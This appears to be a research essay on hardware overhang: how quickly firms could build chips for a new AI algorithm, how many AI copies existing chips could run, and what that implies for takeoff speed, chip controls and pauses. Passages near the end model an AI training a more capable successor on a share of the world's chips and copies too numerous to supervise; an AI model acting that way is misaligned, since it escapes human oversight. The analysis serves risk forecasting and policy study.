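A rich company could probably move a new algorithm onto chips already on sale within months. If the algorithm needed a new kind of chip, the company would have to wait two to three years for large numbers of them. It could hire more engineers, buy a rival's finished design or pay for an earlier place in the manufacturing queue, but spending more would do little to speed up the manufacturing itself.

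### From a new algorithm to a new fleet

| Step | Time it takes now | What money can do |
|---|---|---|
| Port the software to chips on sale | Weeks for a first version, up to two years for full speed | Pay for engineers and AI coding tools |
| Design a new chip and make a first batch | 18 to 24 months | Buy a finished design |
| Raise production to full volume | About five months | Move the order up the queue |
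| Add memory, packaging and factory capacity | Months at existing factories, several years for new ones | Reserve capacity early |
| Install racks in a finished hall | Weeks to months | Pay for more workers and equipment |
| Build a new site and bring it to a gigawatt | One to 3.6 years | Buy generators, or reuse old halls |

The two-year figure for porting is the gap between the release of Nvidia's H100 in 2022 and the version of FlashAttention that used most of the chip's speed. AI systems that write chip code have probably shortened this since. Dean estimates that a chip takes 18 to 24 months to reach a data centre. Google says its first TPU took 15 months.

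The five-month figure is the time between the announcement that Samsung had begun making Nvidia's Groq 3 chips and the start of full production, according to *Samsung Foundry begins full mass production of Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX chip* (Shaik, 2026).

Money speeds up manufacturing less than any other stage. A wafer goes through hundreds of steps in a fixed order, which takes roughly three months for an advanced chip. A customer can pay for priority at each machine, but this delays other customers' wafers. Ordering more wafers produces more chips, but the first one doesn't arrive any sooner.

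Parts can also run short. In November 2026 Nvidia announced agreements with Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics to supply more substrates, the small layered boards that connect a chip to the rest of its machine. The agreements cover more production at existing factories. Building a new factory takes much longer. TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips, announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024.

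Installation is easier to speed up. In 2024 xAI installed 100,000 GPUs in a disused factory in Memphis in 122 days. But a company with the money for a new site may still have to wait. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that in October Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering data-centre capacity. Meta is helping to pay for data centres in Texas and Louisiana that it will start to lease only in 2028 and 2029.

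Some changes of algorithm would require fewer of these steps. If the algorithm ran acceptably on GPUs, porting would be enough. If it suited a chip that already sells in small numbers, such as the Cerebras wafer, a company could have its first machines within months and a large fleet once the maker had expanded production. If nobody had designed the right chip, designing it and reaching full production would together take 23 to 29 months, and filling data centres would take more time after that. The company could avoid waiting for power by removing old racks.

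Large buyers' spending is growing so fast that a new platform could make up much of their hardware without their scrapping any old machines. Fitzgerald estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have made more than $2 trillion in capital expenditures to date, and thinks they will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027 alone. If they spent all of that year's money on a new platform, it would account for nearly a third of their total capital spending through 2027.

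Factories couldn't switch to a new chip design quickly. Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest platform, brought in $20 billion in its first quarter on sale, or 19% of Nvidia's $107.6 billion data-centre revenue (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). Nvidia had planned Vera Rubin for years, so an unexpected design from a smaller company would probably take longer to reach that share.

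### Spare cash and money already promised

The four largest buyers have raised their spending plans during 2026. Fitzgerald lists their guidance for the year:

| Company | Plan in January | Plan in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |
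| Total | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

Capital spending leaves the four companies with little of the cash their businesses generate. Their combined free cash flow, the amount left over, was $62.4 billion over the year to September, 70% less than a year earlier. Amazon, Google and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter.

At Epoch AI's estimate of $30 billion per gigawatt of computing hardware, $62.4 billion would buy about two gigawatts. The companies could buy far more by changing what they order. About 65% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went to servers and networking. If the same share applied to all four companies' spending for the year, that hardware would account for about $475 billion, enough for 16 gigawatts. A company would therefore pay for a new platform mainly out of its future hardware budget, unless it had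 already promised that money to its current suppliers.

Much of the cash is already promised. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had $924.4 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September, more than four and a half times its planned capital spending for 2026. The commitments include chips, servers, electricity and video rights, and some run past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Alphabet has also signed $130.5 billion of data-centre and energy leases that have not begun, and guaranteed $98.5 billion of other companies' data-centre and power costs.

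Firms could still use their electricity and buildings with different chips. They would find it harder to get value from their orders for today's chips and servers, unless the suppliers agreed to deliver something else. Nvidia had a similar problem on a smaller scale in 2025, when a new US export rule cut demand for its H20 chip in China. Excess stock and purchase obligations cost it $4.5 billion.

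Alphabet already relies on outside money. Its operations brought in $42.3 billion in the third quarter and its capital spending was $51.4 billion, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. In the same quarter it borrowed $28.7 billion by selling notes and raised $12.4 billion by selling shares. A company that can raise $41 billion in three months could pay for a lot of new hardware, though it might get worse terms just after a new algorithm had reduced the value of its existing chips.

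Nvidia has more money to spare. It held $22.4 billion of cash and $42.8 billion of marketable shares at the end of July, according to a copy of its accounts on OpenCapital. In the quarter ending that month, it returned about $26 billion to shareholders, which it could have spent on new designs (Nvidia, 2026). But its commitments to suppliers and customers had reached $540 billion by November, according to Shilov, which is more than a year of revenue at the current rate.

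### How companies have added new kinds of chip

Anthropic runs Claude on Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs, so its engineers already know how to move a model between platforms and could try a new algorithm on all three. Using several platforms also creates more opportunities for faults. In September 2025 Anthropic traced weeks of poor answers from Claude to three faults, two of which arose on its TPU servers.

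This mixed fleet protects Anthropic against a shortage or price rise at one supplier. It offers less protection against a change of algorithm, because all three chips get most of their speed from matrix multiplication.

Google designs its own chips, so it has the most control over what they can do and can start a new design without persuading a supplier that the market will be large enough. But it has had chip teams for over a decade, while Anthropic began developing its own chip only in 2026. A company that first had to hire a team would probably need longer than Dean's 18 to 24 months.

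Nvidia saved time by licensing a rival's design. It made its deal with Groq on 24 December 2025 and presented the first resulting chip three months later, although Techzine's *Nvidia’s Groq 3 LPU targets agentic AI inference at GTC 2026* (2026) points out that most of the development must have come before the deal. Nvidia built the rack quickly by reusing the modular frame of its GPU racks, according to CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU*. Full production followed in August, eight months after the deal, which is about a third of the time a new design would take by the estimates above.

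The $20 billion price usually given for Nvidia's deal with Groq comes from a CNBC report on which both companies declined to comment, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. According to TheEnergyMag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026), Nvidia's annual report gives a total of $17 billion, with $13 billion paid at closing and $4 billion due within a year. Nvidia recorded only $2.5 billion of this as developed technology and $14.4 billion as goodwill, the accounting term for what a buyer pays beyond the assets it can identify. Nvidia was presumably paying for Groq's engineers and to save the years it would have needed to catch up with them.

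In January 2026, OpenAI arranged to add a different chip architecture by agreeing to buy 750 megawatts of computing power from Cerebras, in a deal reportedly worth more than $10 billion. OpenAI did not have to design a chip or buy a chip company, but the machines will arrive in stages until 2028, so even a very large customer has to wait for supply.

Nvidia's December agreement with Cerebras combines GB300 racks and Cerebras wafers in one system. Nvidia's Dynamo software schedules the work, and Cerebras' KVPortal software moves the stored results of the reading stage from one machine to the other (Peddie, 2026, *Cerebras and Nvidia split the inference job*). Nvidia says that installation in customers' data centres has begun and that newer machines from both companies will follow in 2027. The companies did not disclose the financial terms (The News International, 2026, *NVIDIA and Cerebras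 team up on disaggregated AI inference for agents*), and they have published no benchmarks, power figures or customer names (Voltgrid News).

Shared rack designs could make later changes cheaper. Nvidia now lets other companies' chips use its fast links inside a rack. StorageReview reports that data-centre operators can keep the same power, cooling and network designs while changing the proportions of GPUs, Groq chips and custom chips. Nvidia and Cerebras are exploring whether Cerebras machines could use these designs. If they could, an operator might replace the chips and keep more of the rack than is possible today.

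Companies made all these deals to run today's language models, so the deals show how fast a company can add a chip when it knows exactly what work the chip will do. After a paradigm shift, companies would first have to find out what the new algorithm needs and whether it will last.

### Insurance against a change of algorithm

A company could also prepare before anyone finds a new algorithm. In *Hardware Hedging Scaling Risks*, Gwern proposed that companies with huge GPU fleets buy options on Cerebras hardware, which would give them the right to buy machines later on agreed terms. If training became highly serial, a company would use its options to get the fast chips it needed. Otherwise, it would lose only the price of the options.

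A bolder version is for the company to buy some machines immediately, with options on more. If its own researchers made serial training work, it could expand quickly and try to buy up the supply of machines before competitors reacted. If a competitor succeeded first, the company could still train a serial model on the machines it had, perhaps somewhat more slowly, and then run the model on its GPUs. Gwern thought this could give it years to adapt.

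Gwern suggested spending more than $100 million to protect an investment of more than $100 billion, a ratio of about 0.1%. For the four companies in the table, 0.1% of this year's spending is about $730 million, which they spend in about nine hours.

The insurance is worth buying if:

probability of the shift × loss avoided > price of the insurance

Suppose the machines would save a company $20 billion after a shift to serial training. Spending $100 million on them is worthwhile if the chance of the shift during the life of the option is above 0.5%. Gwern puts the chance below 25% and gives no lower limit, but even at 2% the company could justify paying up to $400 million.

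Gwern expected the options to be cheap because Cerebras seemed to be ignoring serial training and would undervalue them. At the time, the company was worth about $4 billion and had no clear advantage in AI work. It has since found large customers. An option would oblige Cerebras to reserve production for a holder who might never buy, so it would now want at least the profit it could earn by selling to someone else.

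Cerebras's share price has varied a lot. Inquisitr's *Cerebras shares jump more than 19% on multiyear AI inference deal* (2026) reports that the day before the Nvidia announcement, the shares were about 46% below their initial price of $185, and that they reached $126 the next morning. A company that bought a stake as insurance would have to accept these swings, most of which have nothing to do with serial training.

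Buying a few machines outright may now be simpler. At an assumed price of $3 million each, $100 million would buy 33. Together they could hold a model with about 90 billion parameters while training it, although communication between wafers would slow each training step.

OpenAI may already have this protection because it contracted for 750 megawatts of Cerebras computing capacity to get faster answers. If each Cerebras machine needs about 30 kilowatts including cooling, that would run roughly 25,000 machines. A serial training run would need only a small fraction of them, provided the contract lets OpenAI use them for training.

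Cerebras machines would help little if the new algorithm needed a huge memory or neuromorphic chips, and a company would have to buy a separate hedge against each possibility. Reserved factory capacity would cover more of these possibilities, since almost any new chip has to come from one of a few manufacturers. *What crash?* (2025), which takes up Gwern's proposal, argues that competition between more chip designs would move profits from the designers to manufacturers such as TSMC. Shares in those manufacturers might therefore offset some of the loss whichever design won.

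### AI tools and the time it takes to design a chip

AI has made some parts of chip design much faster. Engineers assemble a chip from a library of small standard circuits. Nvidia has to redraw this library for each new manufacturing process, which used to take eight engineers ten months. An AI system now does it overnight, according to Tom's Hardware. Other Nvidia systems learn by trial and error to lay out circuits. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, said that some of their "totally bizarre designs" were 20% or 30% better than human ones.

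These tools have been in use for years. Nvidia presented the system for standard circuits in 2021 and one for adders, the circuits that add numbers, in 2022. In 2023, according to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*, Google described using a similar method to arrange the parts of its TPUs. Nvidia also uses AI agents to run many experiments early in a project, when engineers are choosing between overall designs. These experiments would help most with an unfamiliar algorithm, because nobody would know yet which design suited it.

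Saving ten months on one task doesn't shorten the project by ten months, because other engineers are working on other tasks at the same time. Factory time also limits the gain. Suppose design and checking take 12 months, and manufacturing, packaging and testing take nine. If AI halved the time for design and checking, the chip would be ready in 15 months instead of 21, and if AI cut that time to zero, the chip would still take nine months.

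AI might save more time by finding mistakes before manufacturing starts. A serious fault in the first batch can force a company to correct the design and manufacture the chip again, which adds months. Nvidia says it is still a long way from designing a chip without human engineers.

### Why established companies might be slow

Even a company with plenty of money may fail to see that it needs a different kind of product. In *Architectural Innovation* (1990), Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark studied this problem among makers of photolithographic aligners, the machines that print circuit patterns on silicon. Between 1962 and 1986 the industry went through five generations of machine, led in turn by Cobilt, Canon, Perkin-Elmer, GCA and Nikon. Most of the earlier leaders invested heavily in the next generation and had little success with it.

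The leaders usually understood the parts of the new machines, because these had changed little. The main change was in how the parts worked together, which Henderson and Clark called the product's architecture. A successful company organises its teams around one architecture. Its engineers learn which problems matter, whom to ask about them and what they can safely ignore. They stop noticing these habits, and then apply them to a new product that requires different ones.

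Kasper Instruments, another early manufacturer, is their clearest example. Its first machines pressed a patterned mask directly against the silicon. The next generation held the mask a tiny distance away, so the accuracy of the gap depended on parts of the machine that had mattered less before. Kasper's engineers treated the new machine as a small variation on the old one. When customers complained about it, the engineers blamed the way customers were using it. They then examined Canon's much better machine and concluded it was a copy of their own.

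An AI chip company could make the same mistake. If a new algorithm needed each step to finish quickly, engineers who had spent their careers increasing the number of calculations per second might add more matrix units and blame the algorithm for using them badly. AI labs could also be slow to change, since they have organised their software and research teams around transformers.

Companies may also stay with a platform because they have already spent so much on it. It makes sense to keep running a rack that earns enough to cover its electricity bill, but past spending is no reason to order another. Managers who approved the old racks might find this hard to accept. A customer may also hesitate to leave Nvidia if Nvidia is a shareholder. Nvidia used more than $70 billion of its cash to buy shares in partners and customers in its last financial year, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Spent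 $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026). Critics object to its investments in customers such as OpenAI and CoreWeave. OpenAI signed a contract with Cerebras despite Nvidia's investment.

Nvidia's recent behaviour is some evidence against both worries. 3DTested's *How Nvidia's $20 billion Groq 3 LPU deal* (2026) reports that the Groq rack is Nvidia's first that is not built around GPUs. Nvidia gave the rack the place it had planned for its own Rubin CPX. But the Groq chips run the same models as before and make Nvidia's GPUs more useful. A chip that replaced the GPUs would be a harder test, because data centres provide 93% of Nvidia's revenue.

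Changing hardware is easier for companies that buy chips than for those that sell them. A buyer has to port its software, sign a contract and find room for the machines, but it doesn't need to know how to design chips. In Henderson and Clark's example, the leading manufacturer changed with every generation because the customers, which were chip companies, kept buying the better machine from a new supplier.

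If all the large buyers wanted the same new chip at once, they would compete for the output of factories that are already full. The richest would probably get most of the early supply, so the average company would switch more slowly than a forecast based on one company's budget would suggest.

Google could switch to outside chips for its own AI, but it now also sells complete TPU systems to other companies. Alphabet's inventory rose from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion in September 2026. A new algorithm that ran poorly on TPUs would threaten some of Google's sales and give it a reason to keep improving the TPU after a company that only buys chips would have switched to other hardware.

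## Would there still be an overhang if the new algorithm ran badly on existing chips?

A hardware overhang can survive a poor fit between algorithm and chip. If each copy of the new system needs little computing power, the installed base could run a great many copies even while wasting nearly all of its rated speed. The number depends on three quantities:

copies that can run = installed speed / efficiency penalty / speed one copy needs

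### How many copies could the installed base run?

Epoch AI counts different kinds of AI chip in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100, which its *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives as 1,979 trillion operations a second. In July 2026 the world's 60 or so largest AI data centres, some of them unfinished, came to about 12 million H100-equivalents. That was roughly 27% of all AI computing power in use, according to Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, so the total was about 44 million.

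Sales figures give a similar number. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that manufacturers had sold 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, triple the total a year earlier, and that chips go into use about three months after they are sold. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that quarterly sales have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, about 42 million would be running by the end of 2026.

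Multiplying 44 million by the H100's speed gives about 9 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations a second. In mid-2025 the total was about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup>. The table combines both totals with two very different estimates of what one copy needs. The lower estimate comes from Byrnes, and the higher was the median forecast on the prediction website Metaculus in January 2023.

| Speed one copy needs | Efficiency penalty | Copies in mid-2025 | Copies in late 2026 |
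|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>14</sup> | 1 (none) | 200 million | 900 million |
| 10<sup>14</sup> | 1,000 | 200,000 | 900,000 |
| 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 1 (none) | 67,000 | 300,000 |
| 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 1,000 | 67 | 300 |

Existing chips could still run 900,000 copies if the new algorithm ran on them with a thousandfold penalty, and 300,000 if it instead needed a large amount of computing power. The overhang would nearly disappear only if both were true.

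These are upper limits. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* warns that rated speed is an imperfect guide to real performance and that its totals do not subtract retired chips. Memory can also limit the number of copies before speed does. One H100 is fast enough to run 20 copies at 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second each, but its 80 gigabytes of memory would leave only 4 gigabytes per copy. If each copy needed 10 gigabytes of its own, and other chips had the same ratio of memory to speed, the installed base would hold about 350 million copies, or 35 million if each needed 100 gigabytes.

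The formula also counts a thousand slow copies as equal to one fast one, which is wrong for a serial algorithm because adding chips doesn't speed up each copy. A copy running at a thousandth of human speed would take almost three years to do a day's work, however many others ran beside it.

The penalty can change quickly even for a familiar kind of work. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while rated 8-bit speed grew only 2.6-fold. The average penalty for running agents therefore fell by more than 40%. Chip makers already knew what that work required, but they would need time to learn what a new algorithm required.

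### Byrnes's case for one gaming GPU

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes estimated how much computing power it would take to run an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, about three years after the method became widely known. The estimate uses the human brain as an upper limit:

1. The brain has about 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on a signal between 0.1 and 1 times a second. That makes 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> signals a second. Byrnes adapted these figures from a study by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose own range went up to 10<sup>15</sup>.
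2. Carlsmith settled on 1 to 100 calculations per signal. Byrnes chose 1, partly because one account of how neurons combine signals needs little more than simple logic such as "and" and "or". The result is at most 10<sup>14</sup> calculations a second.
3. A program that used the brain's method directly should need much less than one that simulated neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers far faster than it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the same sum. Byrnes guessed that this saves a factor of 100, without offering a justification, and treated 10<sup>14</sup> as a very cautious limit.
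4. About a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, seems to store the sort of knowledge that a language model of 2022 had. Byrnes thought this would compress to about 10<sup>10</sup> bits. The whole cortex would then hold about 10<sup>11</sup> bits, or roughly 10 gigabytes.

Nvidia's RTX 4090, a GPU for gaming PCs, does 8.3 × 10<sup>13</sup> calculations a second and could read 10 gigabytes 100 times a second. Byrnes gave a 75% probability that one such PC would be enough for human-level AI at human speed, and an 85% probability that a top gaming PC from 2033 would manage at least a fifth of human speed.

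The RTX 4090 figure is the speed of the card's programmable cores, so an algorithm could leave the matrix units idle and still fit Byrnes's estimate. Scattered memory reads would be a bigger problem than idle matrix units.

In June 2024 Byrnes raised the memory estimate to 100 gigabytes after considering people with exceptional memories, one of whom had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. The RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes. Byrnes kept the probabilities the same. Byrnes had argued earlier that most of what a person knows is dormant at any moment, and if so, a PC could keep most of the data in slower, cheaper memory.

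Byrnes considers the Metaculus forecast at least 3,000 times too high. But his estimate and the forecast may describe different systems, since forecasters may have imagined a scaled-up version of current models, and their question set a much lower standard than von Neumann's ability.

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, extended the argument to training. The new AI would learn from scratch with about a thousandth of the computation that OpenAI used to train GPT-4, or about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. Byrnes expected researchers to use about ten H100s for a couple of weeks. At their full 8-bit speed, ten H100s would perform that many operations in 12 days.

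If the new algorithm ran a thousand times slower on existing chips, the same ten chips would need 32 years instead of 12 days, and finishing in 12 days would take 10,000 chips. At $2.74 an hour, the average H100 rent in mid-October, the cost would rise from about $8,000 to $8 million. The claim that almost anyone could train such an AI therefore depends on Byrnes's expectation that GPUs will work "well enough" after some software work.

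### Objections to the estimate

In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, the engineer Jacob Cannell also starts from the brain but reaches a higher estimate. He accepts 10<sup>14</sup> signals a second but equates them with perhaps 10<sup>16</sup> calculations on a GPU, because the brain's activity is sparse and GPUs work best on dense blocks of numbers. That hundredfold penalty would leave nine million copies.

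Cannell's memory figure of 10 terabytes per brain has a greater effect. It is a thousand times Byrnes's first estimate, and at that size the installed base could hold only about 350,000 copies. The two disagree about whether an AI would need to store something for every synapse or only the knowledge the synapses encode. Byrnes lists this among the more likely ways the gaming-PC estimate could be badly wrong.

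Critics also point out that many of the brain's connections run over long distances, so a signal can get from any neuron to almost any other in a few steps. GPUs process neighbouring data well but are poor at simulating a dense web of such links. This wiring might also help only in very large networks, in which case a researcher with one or two GPUs would never see the benefit.

Memory delay is unlikely to be the obstacle, because neurons are slow. If the brain takes about 100 steps a second, each lasts 10 milliseconds, long enough for a GPU to make 25,000 memory reads one after another. The volume of memory traffic is a bigger problem. An H100 fetches data in blocks of 32 bytes, so it can read about 100 billion scattered items a second. Reading a separate item for each of 10<sup>14</sup> signals a second would occupy about 1,000 H100s, a nearly 20,000-fold penalty. Even then, the installed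 base could run about 45,000 copies.

Byrnes would expect good software to avoid most of that traffic. Hundreds of thousands of small patches of the visual cortex probably each learn to detect edges separately, whereas an image network stores one edge detector and applies it everywhere. This reuse raises arithmetic intensity, which suits a GPU. But the visual cortex is only 18% of the cortex, and Byrnes admits he has no equally neat explanation for most of the rest.

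Another objection is that the large gain in efficiency is speculative. Cannell argues that evolution arrived at similar brain designs in several separate lines of animals, and that AI researchers rediscovered the same solutions. A method many thousands of times better would have to be very hard to find, and would also have to run well on hardware that is "increasingly optimized for the current paradigm".

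This is a good reason to doubt a sudden leap on GPUs, but a weaker reason to doubt that a better method exists, because researchers have mostly searched among methods that GPUs run well. Byrnes's evidence for a better method is the cortex, which learns to do science by a process that nobody can yet explain or reproduce. But Byrnes also thinks that if the estimate is wrong, the most likely reason is that researchers will miss one of the brain's tricks and make up for it with much more hardware.

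A long comment under *Foom & Doom 1* argues that early versions of a new method are inefficient in any case, so somebody with a large cluster should be able to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. The commenter expects progress to depend on how quickly researchers close an efficiency gap of perhaps a thousandfold between early versions and the brain. In the formula, this gap has the same effect as a thousandfold penalty for running badly on the chips. If both applied, they would multiply to a million, leaving 900 copies.

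Byrnes and the commenter also disagree about how much research it would take to get from the first impressive result to superintelligence. Byrnes expects between 0 and 30 person-years, because the core idea should be fairly simple. The commenter replies that someone could explain the core of a modern language model in 30 pages, yet reaching today's models took many years.

Porting could add to the delay. Byrnes expects porting to happen early because few people would start a year-long training run if a few months' work could make it much shorter. That is plausible for a method that splits easily into parallel parts. But earlier ports have a mixed record, and the one for LSTMs came eight years after the field had moved on.

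Cannell also used the supply of chips to argue against a takeoff lasting only days or weeks. To improve itself substantially, an AI would have to train a successor with about ten times as much computing power. When Cannell wrote, the world had fewer than a million high-end AI GPUs, which could together do about 10<sup>26</sup> operations a day. A training run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations would have taken ten days on all of them. Today's installed base could do it in about three hours at full speed, or 32 hours if the AI controlled only a tenth of the chips. A thousandfold penalty would make the limit tighter than it was when Cannell wrote, because the same run would take 133 days on every AI chip in the world.

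### What has changed since 2025?

Byrnes's forecast assumes that language models will never reach human-level AI, however much developers extend them. Progress since 2025 has weakened that assumption.

The models' general abilities are still improving. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch AI's capabilities index, scoring above the earlier trend, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

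A record score falls short of Byrnes's standard of an AI that can plan, found and build a company to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help. But Byrnes expected language models to remain research aids, comparable to a programming library. That now looks like an underestimate, since they have already helped write chip code that beat Nvidia's own software in many tests. If a simple and much better algorithm exists, current models could help find it sooner than the 5 to 25 years Byrnes suggested, and could also help port it.

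If current models themselves reach human level, poor fit will not be a problem for the first such systems, because they will run on chips designed for their kind of arithmetic. It could still matter for any new algorithm those systems invent.

### Small or large needs, good or poor fit

The next table shows both estimates of what a copy needs, each with a good fit (no penalty) and a poor one (a penalty of 1,000). Rents are based on $2.74 an hour for an H100. The last column uses OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

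| Need per copy | Fit | H100s per copy | Rent per copy per hour | Copies OpenAI could have run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Good | 1/20 | $0.14 | 34 million |
| Small | Poor | 50 | $140 | 34,000 |
| Large | Good | 150 | $415 | 11,000 |
| Large | Poor | 150,000 | $415,000 | 11 |

A commenter on an AI Impacts post about overhang suggested that the absolute cost of running a system matters more than the gap between its training and running costs. The rents support this, since almost anyone could afford a copy at $0.14 an hour, but at $415,000 an hour a copy would cost $3.6 billion a year.

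Cost also determines whether the new system could take chips away from other work. Few accelerators are idle, and demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than supply (Sevilla, 2026, *Is a compute crunch coming?*). A human-level AI worker costing $0.14 an hour would be worth more than almost anything the chips do now, so its owners could outbid existing customers even if chip rents rose many times over.

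**If the algorithm needed little compute and ran well on existing chips**, takeoff would be most sudden. Byrnes expects the method to go from obscure research to superintelligence in two years at most, and possibly in less than a week. Companies might not have released a product by then. Tens of thousands of groups could probably train such a system.

Controls on data-centre chips would do little in this case. Since 2022, about 10% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in China, compared with 72% in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. On Byrnes's figures, even that 10% could run nearly 90 million copies. Gaming GPUs would be even harder to track because so many belong to private individuals. Controls could still affect who ran the most copies, but Byrnes thinks a careless group with only a few could cause a catastrophe.

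**Small needs and a poor fit** would probably lead to takeoff in two stages. The first systems would cost about as much per hour as a skilled professional, and the installed base could run up to 900,000 of them. Some of this large workforce could work on porting the algorithm to existing chips. If they reduced the penalty from 1,000 to 10, the limit would rise to 90 million without any new chips. The stages might be months apart if software caused most of the penalty, or years apart if the algorithm needed different hardware.

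Training would cost millions of dollars instead of thousands, which many companies, universities and governments could still pay. Controls on accelerators would slow them down at first. But an algorithm that fits accelerators badly may suit another chip that is already common. If it ran best on ordinary CPUs, as SLIDE did, rules that restrict chips based on their speed at matrix arithmetic would not cover the chips best suited to it.

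The case with **large needs and a good fit** would be most like the present. The installed base of chips could run 300,000 copies at human speed, enough to speed up AI research considerably, and further growth would depend on chip production and better algorithms. Takeoff could still happen within a few years, since the installed base tripled in 2025.

Only the largest companies and a few governments could take part fully. Five companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power in late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Controls on data-centre chips would be most effective in this case, because inspectors could find most of the relevant hardware at a small number of very large sites.

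At human speed, 300,000 copies is fairly close to the 900,000 possible with small needs and a poor fit, but the two situations would develop differently. A system that fits the chips poorly could become up to a thousand times cheaper to run if it were ported or given a new chip, without changing what it calculates. Someone who knew only the number of copies could badly misjudge how soon there might be many more.

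**Large computing needs and a poor fit with existing chips** would leave almost no overhang. One copy would require 150,000 H100s, so a few leading labs might demonstrate the system but could not deploy it widely. Wider deployment would have to wait two to three years, until a new chip was available in large numbers. That delay would give governments some warning, unless the labs kept the result secret.

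Takeoff could still be fast once chips suited to the new algorithm arrived, because the software would be ready and buyers would want as many chips as factories could make. By then, restrictions on today's accelerators would have little effect, but governments could still have a large effect by restricting the few factories able to make the new chip, as long as officials knew which design to look for.

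### Does the overhang argue for haste?

Some people worried about AI risk have argued that developers should advance quickly to prevent an overhang. They reason that if the most capable AI always needs a large share of the world's hardware, no single discovery can produce thousands of fast copies at once, and people have time to adapt. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a version of this argument in 2023 when he said that an earlier arrival would probably mean a slower takeoff, with "less of a compute overhang". The same reasoning counts against pausing AI development, since chips could accumulate during the pause.

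*Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, rejects the argument for racing ahead. Using all the available hardware might not keep progress gradual, because an AI that at first needed much of the world's computing power might soon discover algorithms and chip designs that made it possible to run a thousand cleverer copies. Training can also create an overhang by itself, since the chips become available for other uses when it ends. Moving faster would also leave less time to learn how to make AI safe, a problem that is far from solved, according to the supplement.

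The supplement adds that Altman went on to build far more computing capacity. This shows a practical difficulty with the argument, though it doesn't refute it. Moving quickly is supposed to keep existing hardware fully used, but the companies that advance AI fastest also buy the most chips, which adds to the stock of hardware.

Byrnes thinks the argument comes too late, because enough hardware already exists. If a copy needs 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, tripling the installed base over another year would raise the maximum number of copies from 900 million to 2.7 billion. Either number would be far too many for people to supervise. If a copy needs 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second, the same growth would raise the maximum from 300,000 to 900,000, which could make a real difference to the speed of takeoff. The case for haste is therefore strongest if the new system needs a lot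 of compute and runs well on existing chips.

There is little historical support for a hardware overhang. AI Impacts found only one precedent, the land speed record, where drivers caught up by using aircraft engines. Even this example required existing hardware to suit a new use.

A poor fit between the new algorithm and existing chips further weakens the case for an overhang. Suppose a pause lasted two years and the installed base of chips tripled each year, reaching about 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations a second. If the next algorithm had a thousandfold penalty on those chips, they could run fewer than 1% as many copies as today's installed base could run with no penalty. Making up for the penalty would take more than six years of tripling. Companies would probably also buy fewer chips during a pause, since they would have fewer new models to train and sell.

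Pauses carry another risk that depends less on the number of chips. A ban on large training runs would not stop researchers from testing new ideas on small models, which is how Byrnes expects the next paradigm to emerge. Byrnes considers such research almost impossible to regulate, and notes that people trying to replace language models can present their work as an answer to public fears about those models. A pause might push more researchers towards methods that need little computing power. If one of those methods succeeded, existing chips could be enough for a sudden takeoff, even if the method ran considerably less efficiently on them.
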